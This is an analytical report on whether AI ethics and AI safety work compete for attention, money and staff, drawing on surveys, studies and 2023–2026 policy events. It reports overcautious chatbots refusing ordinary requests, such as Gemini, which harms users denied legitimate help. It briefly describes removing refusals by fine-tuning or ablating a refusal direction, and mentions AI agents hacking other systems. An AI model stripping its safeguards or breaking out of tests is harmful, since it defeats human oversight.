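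Prabhakar Raghavan, the Google executive in charge, wrote that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had failed to allow for requests where a range made no sense. He added that the model had become far more cautious than Google intended and refused ordinary requests. A simple test with a list of historical subjects would probably have caught the first mistake.

### Did ethics staff cause these failures?

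There is little evidence that ethics teams caused these failures, and in some cases ethics researchers had warned against the methods that failed. The public record doesn't show who chose Gemini's settings or whether an ethics reviewer approved them. It is hard to blame a powerful ethics team, because Google had split up its Responsible Innovation team only weeks before Gemini's failure. But the old team could equally have approved the settings before the split.

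Margaret Mitchell, the former head of Google's Ethical AI team, argued in Time magazine that the company had done too little ethics work. She wrote that an ethics team would have listed the ways people might use the product and seen that a request for a historical scene needs different treatment from a request for a generic doctor. Mitchell had a reason to defend her profession and to criticise the company that dismissed her, but her method predated this criticism, since her model cards had listed intended uses from the start.

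Ethics researchers had also criticised crude filtering. In 2021, *Stochastic Parrots* warned about the common practice of discarding every web page that contained a word from a list of about 400 obscene terms. The list included words that gay people use about themselves, so the filter also removed pages that described gay people positively. Röttger had studied hate speech before he helped to create XSTest.

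Stability AI made a similar mistake with a different motive. In November 2022 it removed sexual images from the training data of Stable Diffusion 2.0, an image generator that anyone could download. Its chief executive said that a freely available model must not combine sexual images with pictures of children. But the filter was so strict that it also removed many ordinary pictures of people, and the model became worse at drawing people. A commenter on Christiano's post described a strong backlash and knew of somebody who had bought a machine with four high-end chips to train a replacement. The "safety theater" post had recommended filtering the training data because users would resent it less than a blocked request, but in this case they resented it a great deal.

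If a company presents a bad filter as ethics or safety, practitioners may not care who was responsible, and may blame the company's ethics staff for something those staff would have advised against.

### How engineers respond to ethics work

Some engineers dismiss ethics work before looking at it closely enough to find faults. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* describes one organisation where diligent ethics staff coached the data scientists, explained the purpose of each step and used training materials based on good academic and industry practice. One data scientist still skipped the fairness and validation sections of a template and filled in only the part about data sources, which she needed for her own task. One team completed its forms after the work was done, to show clients that it had complied. One data scientist, when asked about possible concerns, replied at once that there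 were "no responsible AI concerns for this project".

The researchers suspected that news coverage was partly to blame. The data scientists had read so much about race and gender bias that they thought responsible AI was about nothing else. If a project didn't involve race or gender, they also overlooked its risks to privacy and safety. This is close to what Christiano feared, since a narrow idea of ethics led people to neglect other dangers. However, the researchers didn't test this explanation, and by safety they meant ordinary product safety rather than loss of control.

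The researchers tested a remedy, a tool that takes a description of an engineer's project and writes short stories in which the project hurts someone unexpected. In one, software that schedules lift repairs keeps postponing maintenance on the accessible lift because hardly anyone uses it, until a disabled employee gets trapped for hours. The researchers tried the tool on 29 practitioners, most of whom had no particular interest in ethics. Those who read these stories spent ten times as long looking for possible harms as those who read plainer ones, and found five times as many new categories of harm. The effect may not last, but it suggests that many engineers are bored by ethics work rather than hostile to it, and that better work can win them over.

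Attitudes over longer periods also suggest that weak ethics work doesn't turn practitioners against the field. Deng and colleagues found growing awareness across the industry, and Vaast's 26 interviewees thought AI ethics had become more important between 2020 and 2023, a period that included the dismissals at Google and the first complaints about ChatGPT's refusals. People who agree to two interviews about ethics probably like the subject more than most, but some sign of a backlash should still have appeared if there were one.

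In a much larger survey four months after the Gemini episode, *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked researchers to name the one thing about AI that worried them most, and sorted 3,718 answers into about 50 categories. No category was specifically for censorship, political correctness or models that refuse too much. The closest were regulation (4.0%), which included complaints that there was too little of it, and fear that progress would slow down (1.0%). Other categories may include a few complaints about censorship, and something can irritate researchers without being their greatest worry. Still, 4.5% named bias, so more researchers worried most about the problem Google had tried to fix than about overcorrecting for it.

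### Do people blame safety researchers?

Poor ethics work does turn some practitioners against safety, and the vocabulary the two fields share makes this easy. One commenter on Christiano's post complained that "alignment" had turned into "forcing AI to express the correct politics". Christiano replied that even in the work on ChatGPT, honesty and helpfulness had each mattered more than political correctness. The complaint had some basis, though, because safety researchers had developed the training method that made chatbots so cautious.

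In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023, the investor Marc Andreessen deliberately grouped the fields together, listing "existential risk", "trust and safety" and "tech ethics" among the names of a single campaign against technology. His firm later helped to fund Leading the Future, a political network that supports lighter AI rules. But Andreessen invests in AI companies and would have had reasons to oppose regulation however sensibly chatbots behaved.

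The best-known political reaction came on 23 July 2025, when President Trump signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It allows federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. A supplier that breaks the terms can lose its contract and have to pay to have its system removed. Trump gave Gemini's images as an example of the problem, without naming the product. The government could therefore use a crude attempt at fairness as an argument against fairness work in general.

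The administration treated safety research differently. In a plan published the same day, it told the US standards agency to remove diversity, misinformation and climate change from its guidance on AI risk, but also called for more research on interpretability and on controlling AI systems, and for testing the most capable models for national security risks. Officials who disliked ethics work could evidently tell it apart from technical safety work.

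In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute, replacing "Safety" with "Security", and announced that the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June the Trump administration dropped "safety" from the name of the US AI Safety Institute, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that people had used national security as an excuse for "censorship and regulations". The word "safety" had become a liability, but both institutes went on testing models for severe risks, while ethics work lost its place.

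One small experiment tests whether AI researchers make the same association. AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, has surveyed researchers since 2016 about AI's progress and risks. In 2023 it asked whether society should give AI safety research more priority. Some respondents read a definition of that research with examples such as interpretability and long-term existential risk. Others read the same definition with one more example, finding and reducing bias in AI models. If bias work had a bad reputation that extended to safety, the second group should have been less supportive. Among 1,329 respondents, the difference between the groups was tiny and well within chance. Adding one example to a definition is a weak test, and people who strongly dislike ethics work may not have noticed it, but the result is more direct evidence than the anecdotes on either side.

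In some workplaces, safety had a worse reputation than ethics. A former researcher at a big technology company's AI lab wrote in 2022 that mentioning the risks of very capable AI over lunch was a faux pas. Colleagues found it distracting and a little rude, and suspected that anyone who raised it cared too little about real, underprivileged people. They already accepted fairness as part of their job. The researcher thought safety would benefit from reaching the same status, which is the opposite of what the worry about weak ethics work assumes.

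### Do practitioners resist safety work?

Most AI researchers think safety research should have more priority. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the 2024 survey of people who had published at leading conferences, and according to Alexander, 72% of them held this view. The figure was 49% in 2016, 69% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. Most of the growth came before ChatGPT, so annoyance with chatbots may have slowed a further rise, but it didn't cause support to collapse.

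The question is easy to agree with because its 2023 version counted policy work on how to spread the benefits of AI as "safety research", and hardly anyone opposes that. That year 54% of respondents called the alignment problem at least "very important", but they didn't generally think it was more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI. About 55% thought that people's concerns about future risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. Many practitioners therefore support safety research in general but think the public's fears are confused.

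People who care about risk may also have been more likely to answer. About 15% of those invited did so in 2023, a rate AI Impacts defends in its *FAQ* as better than the 4% in the survey by O'Donovan's group. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, but that counts everyone who opened the survey. They analysed 4,260 responses from 99,516 invitations, or about 4.3%.

Company staff could be more hostile than academics, since they have to live with the restrictions. The evidence is mixed. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in firms were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about AI. But Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 20 of them named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks.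 Those at the leading companies took the possibility of explosive progress more seriously than the academics did. These 25 prominent researchers can't represent engineers at ordinary software firms, but some of them work at the companies where resistance would matter most.

Some practitioners have opposed particular safety proposals. In 2024 the AI researchers Andrew Ng and Fei-Fei Li opposed California's Senate Bill 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models test them for catastrophic risks. They argued that it would hurt people who share models freely and punish developers for what others did with their work. They would have had the same objections even if chatbots had never refused harmless questions. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies publicly supported the bill, which the governor vetoed.

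Needless refusals have done more damage among people who modify models. In May 2023 the software engineer Eric Hartford published instructions for making an "uncensored" chatbot. He deleted refusals and moralising from a set of training examples, then trained a model on the rest. He called what he removed "alignment". He thought it was good for most public products, but objected that it imposed one culture's values and interfered with legitimate uses such as fiction.

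A year later, Andy Arditi and colleagues found a quicker method. In 13 downloadable chatbots, refusal depended largely on a single direction in the model's internal activity, and blocking that direction made the model stop refusing. The edit removes sensible refusals along with silly ones, so a programmer who makes it because the chatbot wouldn't discuss killing a Python process also gets a chatbot that is more likely to explain how to make a bomb. Some people would remove the safeguards anyway, often to get sexual content, but needless refusals give other people a reason to do it. A programmer can do this without disliking safety research, and Arditi and his colleagues were safety researchers themselves.

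### Can weak safety work discredit ethics?

Practitioners could turn against safety if they decided that everyone who warns about AI exaggerates. OpenAI gave them some reason to think so in February 2019, when it held back the full version of GPT-2 for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news. Many researchers regarded this as a publicity stunt. OpenAI released the full model that November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The caution looks more reasonable now that automated text is common, but it made later warnings easier to dismiss.

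Critics have accused AI Impacts of alarmism too. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported objections that asking researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction, as the 2023 survey did, encourages people to take the idea seriously. O'Donovan and colleagues avoided this by letting people name their own worries, and only 3.4% named existential risk. That doesn't contradict the high estimates of extinction risk in the 2024 survey, because a researcher can believe there is a 10% chance of extinction and still worry most about criminals, who are certain to use AI.

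Hype was a more common worry (5.1%) than existential risk. It was the main concern of 10% of those who don't think artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most intellectual work) is inevitable, compared with 2% of those who do. Alarmist safety work would be most likely to put off sceptics like these.

That does not necessarily make them think less of ethics. Ethics researchers have complained about hype for years, so a sceptical engineer may well see them as allies. Researchers who took advanced AI seriously also did not care less about everyday harms. Of those who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable, 5% named privacy as their main worry, compared with 2% of the others.

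## Do the two communities compete for attention, money and staff?

Ethics and safety work compete mainly for things in fixed supply, such as space on a summit's agenda or one team's working hours. There is little sign of competition elsewhere. Reading about AI catastrophes doesn't make people less worried about bias or lost jobs, and mostly different foundations fund the two kinds of work. Inside companies, research on ethics has become scarce compared with research on alignment, but commercial pressure explains this better than fear of extinction does.

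### How the distraction argument works

A 2023 article in Noema explained how the distraction would happen, which most versions of the distraction argument don't do. People and institutions have limited attention, and they take cues from each other about what to focus on. If scientists and executives keep talking about extinction, regulators, the public and other researchers may neglect mass surveillance, disinformation and the military misuse of AI. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda et al., 2025) names both Timnit Gebru and Nick Clegg among the people who make this argument. They are unlikely allies, since Clegg's employer, Meta, had a commercial reason to steer people away from frightening predictions.

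The argument requires both that attention is limited and that extinction risk takes attention from other AI problems. Someone who reads an article about extinction might otherwise have read about football. The article might even lead them to one about facial recognition, and ethics would then gain attention.

A shift in attention may also be justified. In 2023 the journal Nature published an editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, argues that the worse a disaster would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Anyone who accepts this and sees a real chance of extinction will regard the extra attention to it as a correction. The disagreement is then about how likely extinction is, and studies of public attention can't settle that.

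Müller and Spielkamp, writing for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, argue that promises of AI as humanity's saviour obscure who is responsible for the technology, just as predictions of doom do.

Most people who make the distraction argument say that safety work takes attention from ethics. The possibility that ethics work takes attention from safety matters more for AI safety, and researchers have tested it much less.

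### Do people who fear catastrophe care less about present harms?

The best evidence on individuals comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total. The first and third recruited Americans, and the second recruited 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons.

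Participants in three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about its present harms, and the third about its benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the texts would differ in topic but not in how dramatic they were. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing catastrophes and present harms, how likely these were within ten years, and how serious they would be.

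The table shows how much the catastrophe headlines changed people's ratings. A dash means that Hoes and Gilardi report no figure.

| What people rated | Scale | First experiment | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause a catastrophe | 1–5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
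| Impact of present harms | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines clearly made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. The only hint that they distracted people from present harms is the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment. That fall narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they ran, and it disappeared in the larger third experiment. Participants also still rated present harms as more likely than catastrophes.

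This is strong evidence against one version of the distraction argument, but participants can rate both dangers eight out of ten, whereas a legislator with time for only one hearing has to choose. Reading five headlines is also a weak substitute for months of alarming news. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, similarly concludes that the result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

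Daniel Friedrich tested both directions in a smaller survey, a four-week project for a course on AI governance in 2023. He asked 82 students about AI safety and AI bias, and varied which subject came first. Students who thought about one subject first were no less concerned about the other. Those who cared more about one also tended to care more about the other, with a correlation of 0.28.

Friedrich also found that students who thought about safety first were more supportive of policies against bias. This could easily be luck, because he compared the groups on three measures in each direction, and six tests have about a one in four chance of at least one false positive. If the two groups were of equal size, the survey would probably have missed any effect smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations, which is sizeable for a change in question order. It can't rule out a modest loss of concern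 about safety.

A question that forces people to choose is closer to a real trade-off. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked experts which three of 24 areas of AI risk worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Random picking would have given each area 12.5%. The leading choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), the centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%), followed by the loss of a shared sense of reality and dangerous capabilities (21.6% each). As a group, the experts did not favour either community's list of concerns.

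American polls don't suggest that people have a fixed amount of worry either. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals with this concern rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Gallup (2026) found that worry about jobs had grown too, with 79% of Americans expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs. More capable AI may have made people more worried about everything, but if fear of extinction were replacing fear for jobs, worry about jobs should have fallen.

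### Why one resignation got more attention than the hacks

On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a model. According to Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he wrote that AI developers sincerely think AI "could kill us all" by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance of this happening within ten years above 10%.

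Coxon's post drew more than 115 million views, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. A week later, Politico published a poll of 2,064 American adults. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Nearly half wanted a pause in AI development.

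Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, argued in October 2026 that this episode showed how the media favour predictions of extinction over better-documented dangers. AI agents were known to have broken into other organisations' systems that summer, but those hacks received far less coverage than one man's forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor think public warnings of extinction are sincere but wrong, and hinder practical work on cybersecurity and pandemics.

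Their explanation distinguishes concern from salience. People are concerned about AI if they say it worries them when asked. AI is salient if they put it ahead of other issues without prompting, which hardly anyone does. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Gallup polls in which about half a percent of Americans name AI or computer technology as the country's most important problem. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) found a similar gap among 3,008 registered voters three months before Coxon resigned. About 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% ranked AI among their top two issues.

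The Zurich finding and the argument about Coxon can both be true. Hoes and Gilardi measured concern, which can rise for several dangers at once, while Narayanan and Kapoor are writing about news coverage, which editors have to ration. Suppose a newspaper prints ten stories about AI in an ordinary week, nine about present harms and one about extinction. After a resignation like Coxon's, it prints 30, eight of them about present harms. The share about present harms has dropped from 90% to 27%, although there is only one fewer story about them. A survey might find readers as worried about bias as before, even if reporters no longer have time to talk to campaigners against biased software.

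However, Coxon can't have pushed the hacks out of the news, because they had received little coverage before he resigned. Narayanan and Kapoor give more ordinary reasons, which are that hacks are in the news every day and that these did no known harm to the general public. Both stories are also about safety, since safety researchers worry about AI agents breaking out of tests and attacking other companies, so we can't tell from the episode whether ethics lost any coverage.

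The earlier incidents may have helped Coxon's warning spread. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who considers human extinction too unlikely to discuss, writes in his newsletter Interconnects that people had issued similar warnings for years without much effect. He thinks the break-in at Hugging Face and AI's advances in mathematics had made outsiders more willing to listen. Coxon's post cited the Hugging Face attack as a warning, so some of his readers probably learned of it from him.

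Organisation also helped. Coxon had given the Wall Street Journal an exclusive story, and people in the safety community had advance notice. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that researchers at nonprofits quickly amplified his statement, and that some of those groups have funders connected to effective altruism. Money for research can therefore help a community win attention. Seeking publicity was a change for people who, according to Transformer, had long avoided it, partly for fear of setting off a race to build superintelligence.

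Lambert expects the episode to hurt people who worry about AI but don't predict extinction. He argues that those who want to accelerate AI will find it easier to dismiss every warning, including warnings about attacks on infrastructure, as the delusion of "doomers". If he is right, the most dramatic safety story could harm other safety work more than it harms ethics work.

### What the press usually covers

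A longer sample is a better guide to ordinary coverage than one extraordinary fortnight. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected English-language news published between January 2022 and October 2024 from 27 countries, and found 16,312 articles that described a negative effect of AI. They used a language model to sort the effects into categories, and an article could fall into several.

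Economic risks such as lost jobs appeared in about 25% of the articles, privacy in 13.6%, discrimination or bias in 13.0% and existential risks in 7.24%. Existential risks trailed bias even though the period includes the pause letter and the extinction statement of 2023, which brought the first major wave of publicity about extinction. The language model's categories often differed from those chosen by human coders, and the sample ends nearly two years before Coxon resigned, but the gap between bias and existential risks is wide.

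The politics of a news outlet also affects what it covers. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), a study of American coverage, right-wing outlets mentioned existential risk in 9.1% of their articles and left-wing outlets in 6.8%. Attention to discrimination also varied with an outlet's politics. A campaigner against biased software may therefore lose more coverage because of an editor's political views than because of stories about extinction.

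Erich Grunewald, who works on AI governance and is closer to the safety side, used Google search data to estimate whether interest in extinction displaced interest in other topics, controlling for interest in AI as a whole. Searches about extinction jumped in spring 2023, after the pause letter and Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google. An increase of one standard deviation in interest in extinction went with a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, an ethics organisation founded by Joy Buolamwini, and a fall of 0.3 in searches about copyright. Several ethics researchers, including Emily Bender and Meredith Whittaker, also gained Twitter followers unusually fast around that time.

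For most of the topics, Grunewald couldn't distinguish the effect from zero. He thought only copyright might have lost attention, but his figures also show a small fall for "AI ethics", of about 0.1 standard deviations. He called the evidence weak because other events could have affected searches for several topics at once. Still, the evidence makes a collapse of interest in ethics very unlikely.

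### What legislators make time for

Legislators can attend to fewer worries at once than the public can. In 2024 a House of Lords committee warned that exaggerated fears about human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The committee listed cyberattacks and disinformation among the near-term security risks, so it was not simply choosing ethics over safety.

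Grunewald checked what governments did in the months after the 2023 publicity about extinction risk from AI. President Biden's executive order in October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as severe risks. Members of Congress from both parties introduced bills on workers' rights, deepfakes, elections and transparency. If talk of extinction had displaced other concerns, governments should have stopped addressing these subjects.

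By contrast, the British government's AI Safety Summit that November gave three of its four discussions of risk to subjects related to catastrophe, and only one to democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said they didn't mean to play down present harms, which they thought existing national and international bodies could handle better. That division of work is reasonable if those bodies do handle them. A two-day summit has little room for more sessions, so the subjects compete for space there more than in an executive order, which can be lengthened.

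A later case in the European Union shows ethics losing priority more directly. Early drafts of the code of practice for general-purpose models listed large-scale discrimination among the risks that developers of the most capable models had to assess. In March 2025 the third draft moved it to an optional list. The final code names four risks that these developers must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Three of these are standard safety concerns. Developers still have to consider whether a model threatens fundamental rights, and the AI Act deals with biased hiring software separately. But a company with a limited testing budget will spend it first on the risks it must examine.

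Severe risks currently get more official attention in Washington than issues such as discrimination. Bernie Sanders proposed a bill to ban superintelligence in September 2026, and the White House accord signed that month leaves out discrimination. There is little sign now that concerns about jobs and surveillance will crowd extinction out of legislation, which safety campaigners used to fear.

### Did safety research replace ethics research inside companies?

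Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared what companies and universities publish. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated from January 2020 to March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. With the help of a language model, they classified 1,178 of the papers as research on safety and reliability, a category that includes ethics. Companies contributed to 383 of these, and the other 795 came from universities.

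Company research increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing models before release. Strauss and colleagues write that work on ethics and bias "now only receives attention from academic researchers". In a search of the papers, they also found that only 4% of the companies' generative AI papers and 6% of the universities' covered medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion or other areas where products already in use could do serious harm.

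The companies' choices matter because other researchers follow them. Strauss and colleagues credited the companies with less than half as many papers as the universities, after adjusting for how many of each paper's authors worked at each institution. But company papers averaged 78 citations, compared with 22 for university papers.

The claim that only academics now study ethics and bias is probably too strong. Strauss and colleagues left out system cards, where Anthropic, for example, reports its tests for social bias. Their sample also covers only generative AI, so it would miss a study of bias in a company's advertising system or job recommendations. They show that companies publish few research papers on the subject, but a company can test for bias without publishing a paper.

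Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial motives and what they call "x-risk" ideology, the belief that a model's own abilities are the main danger. If that belief drove the change, companies where it is strong should have cut ethics work most, and their safety teams should have gained what the ethics teams lost. Ethics work should have shrunk even at companies that dismiss the risk of extinction if commercial pressure was the cause, and safety work with no product use should also have struggled.

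The evidence fits the second set of predictions better. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, publicly ridiculed fears that AI would cause human extinction, yet Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in 2023 and moved most of its members to generative AI products. Twitter and Microsoft also cut ethics teams without replacing them with people who worked on extinction risk. OpenAI's Superalignment team, whose work had little use in current products, complained that it had too little computing power.

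The pattern of publication supports the same conclusion. Strauss and colleagues found hardly any company papers on the safety of AI agents, although a company worried about losing control of AI should have wanted to study them. Google DeepMind also published much less generative AI research of every kind in 2024 than in 2023. Strauss and colleagues suggest that the company was protecting its competitive position and had shifted from pure research towards its Gemini products.

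Alignment research kept growing because much of it improves the product. A paper on making a chatbot follow instructions counts as alignment in this study, whether or not its authors think about extinction. But if a paper showed that the same chatbot gives worse medical advice to poor patients, the company would have a problem to fix and might face a lawsuit.

Belief in existential risk still explains some of what companies study. Research on whether models have values or consciousness has no obvious commercial purpose, and Strauss and colleagues trace it to the same philosophy. They also think this philosophy led companies to treat bias as part of a model's personality instead of as a statistical error that affects real groups of people. Universities also published little on harms from AI in use, although they face less pressure to sell products. Strauss and colleagues point out that only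 companies have detailed records of how people use their systems, so outsiders may lack the data for such research.

A better test would follow budgets and staff numbers. If a company's ethics budget fell while its safety budget rose by a similar amount and product spending stayed flat, the natural explanation would be that safety work had displaced ethics work. Companies don't publish separate figures for ethics and safety.

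### Competition for staff

The two fields recruit from partly different groups of people. Many corporate ethics staff come from law, social science and the humanities, while technical safety teams mostly want machine learning researchers. A sociologist and an interpretability specialist do not usually compete for the same job. The overlap is greatest among engineers who can measure a model's behaviour, because testing for bias and testing for deception require similar skills.

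Competition is more direct inside teams that handle both kinds of risk, such as Google's responsibility team and Microsoft's reviewers. Unless such a team grows, spending more time on autonomous agents leaves it less time for tools used in hiring. A manager who has to choose will probably favour whichever risk the law requires the company to address or the board is asking about that year.

Shared teams can also save effort. Reviewers who already know a product don't have to learn it again for a second review, and the same test records may work for both. Whether sharing helps or hurts depends largely on whether the company adds staff as it gives the team more risks to cover.

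### Who pays for ethics and safety work outside companies?

Grunewald found no sign that the 2023 publicity about extinction risk from AI had cost ethics organisations their funding. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League a five-year grant of $570,000 in 2021 and a three-year grant of $1.33 million in August 2023, an increase from about $114,000 a year to $443,000. Its support for DAIR, Gebru's institute, rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. Foundations can take many months to approve a grant, so these figures don't rule out a later decline.

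Later pledges don't suggest one. In November 2023 ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's effects on society. In October 2025 a group of ten, led by the MacArthur Foundation and Omidyar Network, promised $500 million over five years through an initiative called Humanity AI. Its areas include democracy, education, work and the arts, so only part of the money will go to what this report calls AI ethics.

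Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has been the largest charitable funder of AI safety. In February 2025 it offered about $40 million for technical safety research in a single call for proposals. That is less than half of what Humanity AI plans to spend in an average year, but the call was only one of Open Philanthropy's programmes, and other donors also support safety, so these figures can't show which community is better funded. Small ethics organisations such as DAIR seem to have far smaller budgets than the leading safety groups.

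Charitable money for one field would seldom have gone to the other. Open Philanthropy's other causes include global health and farm animal welfare, while Ford and MacArthur mostly fund work on inequality, justice and democracy. A new grant for alignment is therefore more likely to come at the expense of malaria nets than of research on biased software. Donors also influence what their side studies. Omidyar Network helped pay for the study by Strauss and colleagues that criticised companies for neglecting harms from AI systems in use. This funding doesn't make the study's numbers wrong, but it is a reason to treat the study with the same care as a safety study funded by Open Philanthropy.

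The two fields are more likely to compete for government research grants and university posts, which either could win. In the United States, politics has recently affected this funding more than rivalry has. In April 2025 the National Science Foundation began to cancel grants on diversity and misinformation, including some for research on technology, because officials objected to the subjects.

### Did government institutes drop bias?

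Britain's institute openly dropped its work on bias when it became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Meyer (2025) writes in Fortune that the government founded it in 2023 mainly to study threats such as chemical weapons and loss of control, with a partial focus on bias and misinformation. In UK Parliament's *Letter AI Security Institute* (2025), Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, told a parliamentary committee that the institute would leave bias and freedom of speech to others, who were already addressing them.

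It is less clear how much work on bias the institute gave up. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, insisted it had focused on security from the start, and Kyle said its work wouldn't change. If they were right, the announcement ended a small programme, or perhaps only a promise of one. Critics thought the announcement mattered as a signal. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, among those who objected. The AI Now Institute (2025) saw a turn towards defence and national security, and warned that using the most capable models in those fields would create its own security risks.

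Safety research did not clearly displace work on bias. The renamed institute kept several current harms on its list, including fraud and child sexual abuse, so the government wasn't simply favoring future dangers over current ones. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* observes that the remaining harms have a clear perpetrator, and that some people had come to associate "AI safety" with partisan issues. A minister who wants to promote the AI industry and stay on good terms with Washington can defend work on bioterrorism more easily than work on racial bias.

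The American institute changed in a similar way. In March 2025 NIST, the US standards agency, sent the institute's outside research partners a new agreement. NIST had previously encouraged them to find and fix models that discriminated by race, gender, age or wealth. In the new agreement it dropped this and asked them to reduce "ideological bias" instead. It also removed "AI fairness" and "responsible AI" from the skills it sought, along with "AI safety".
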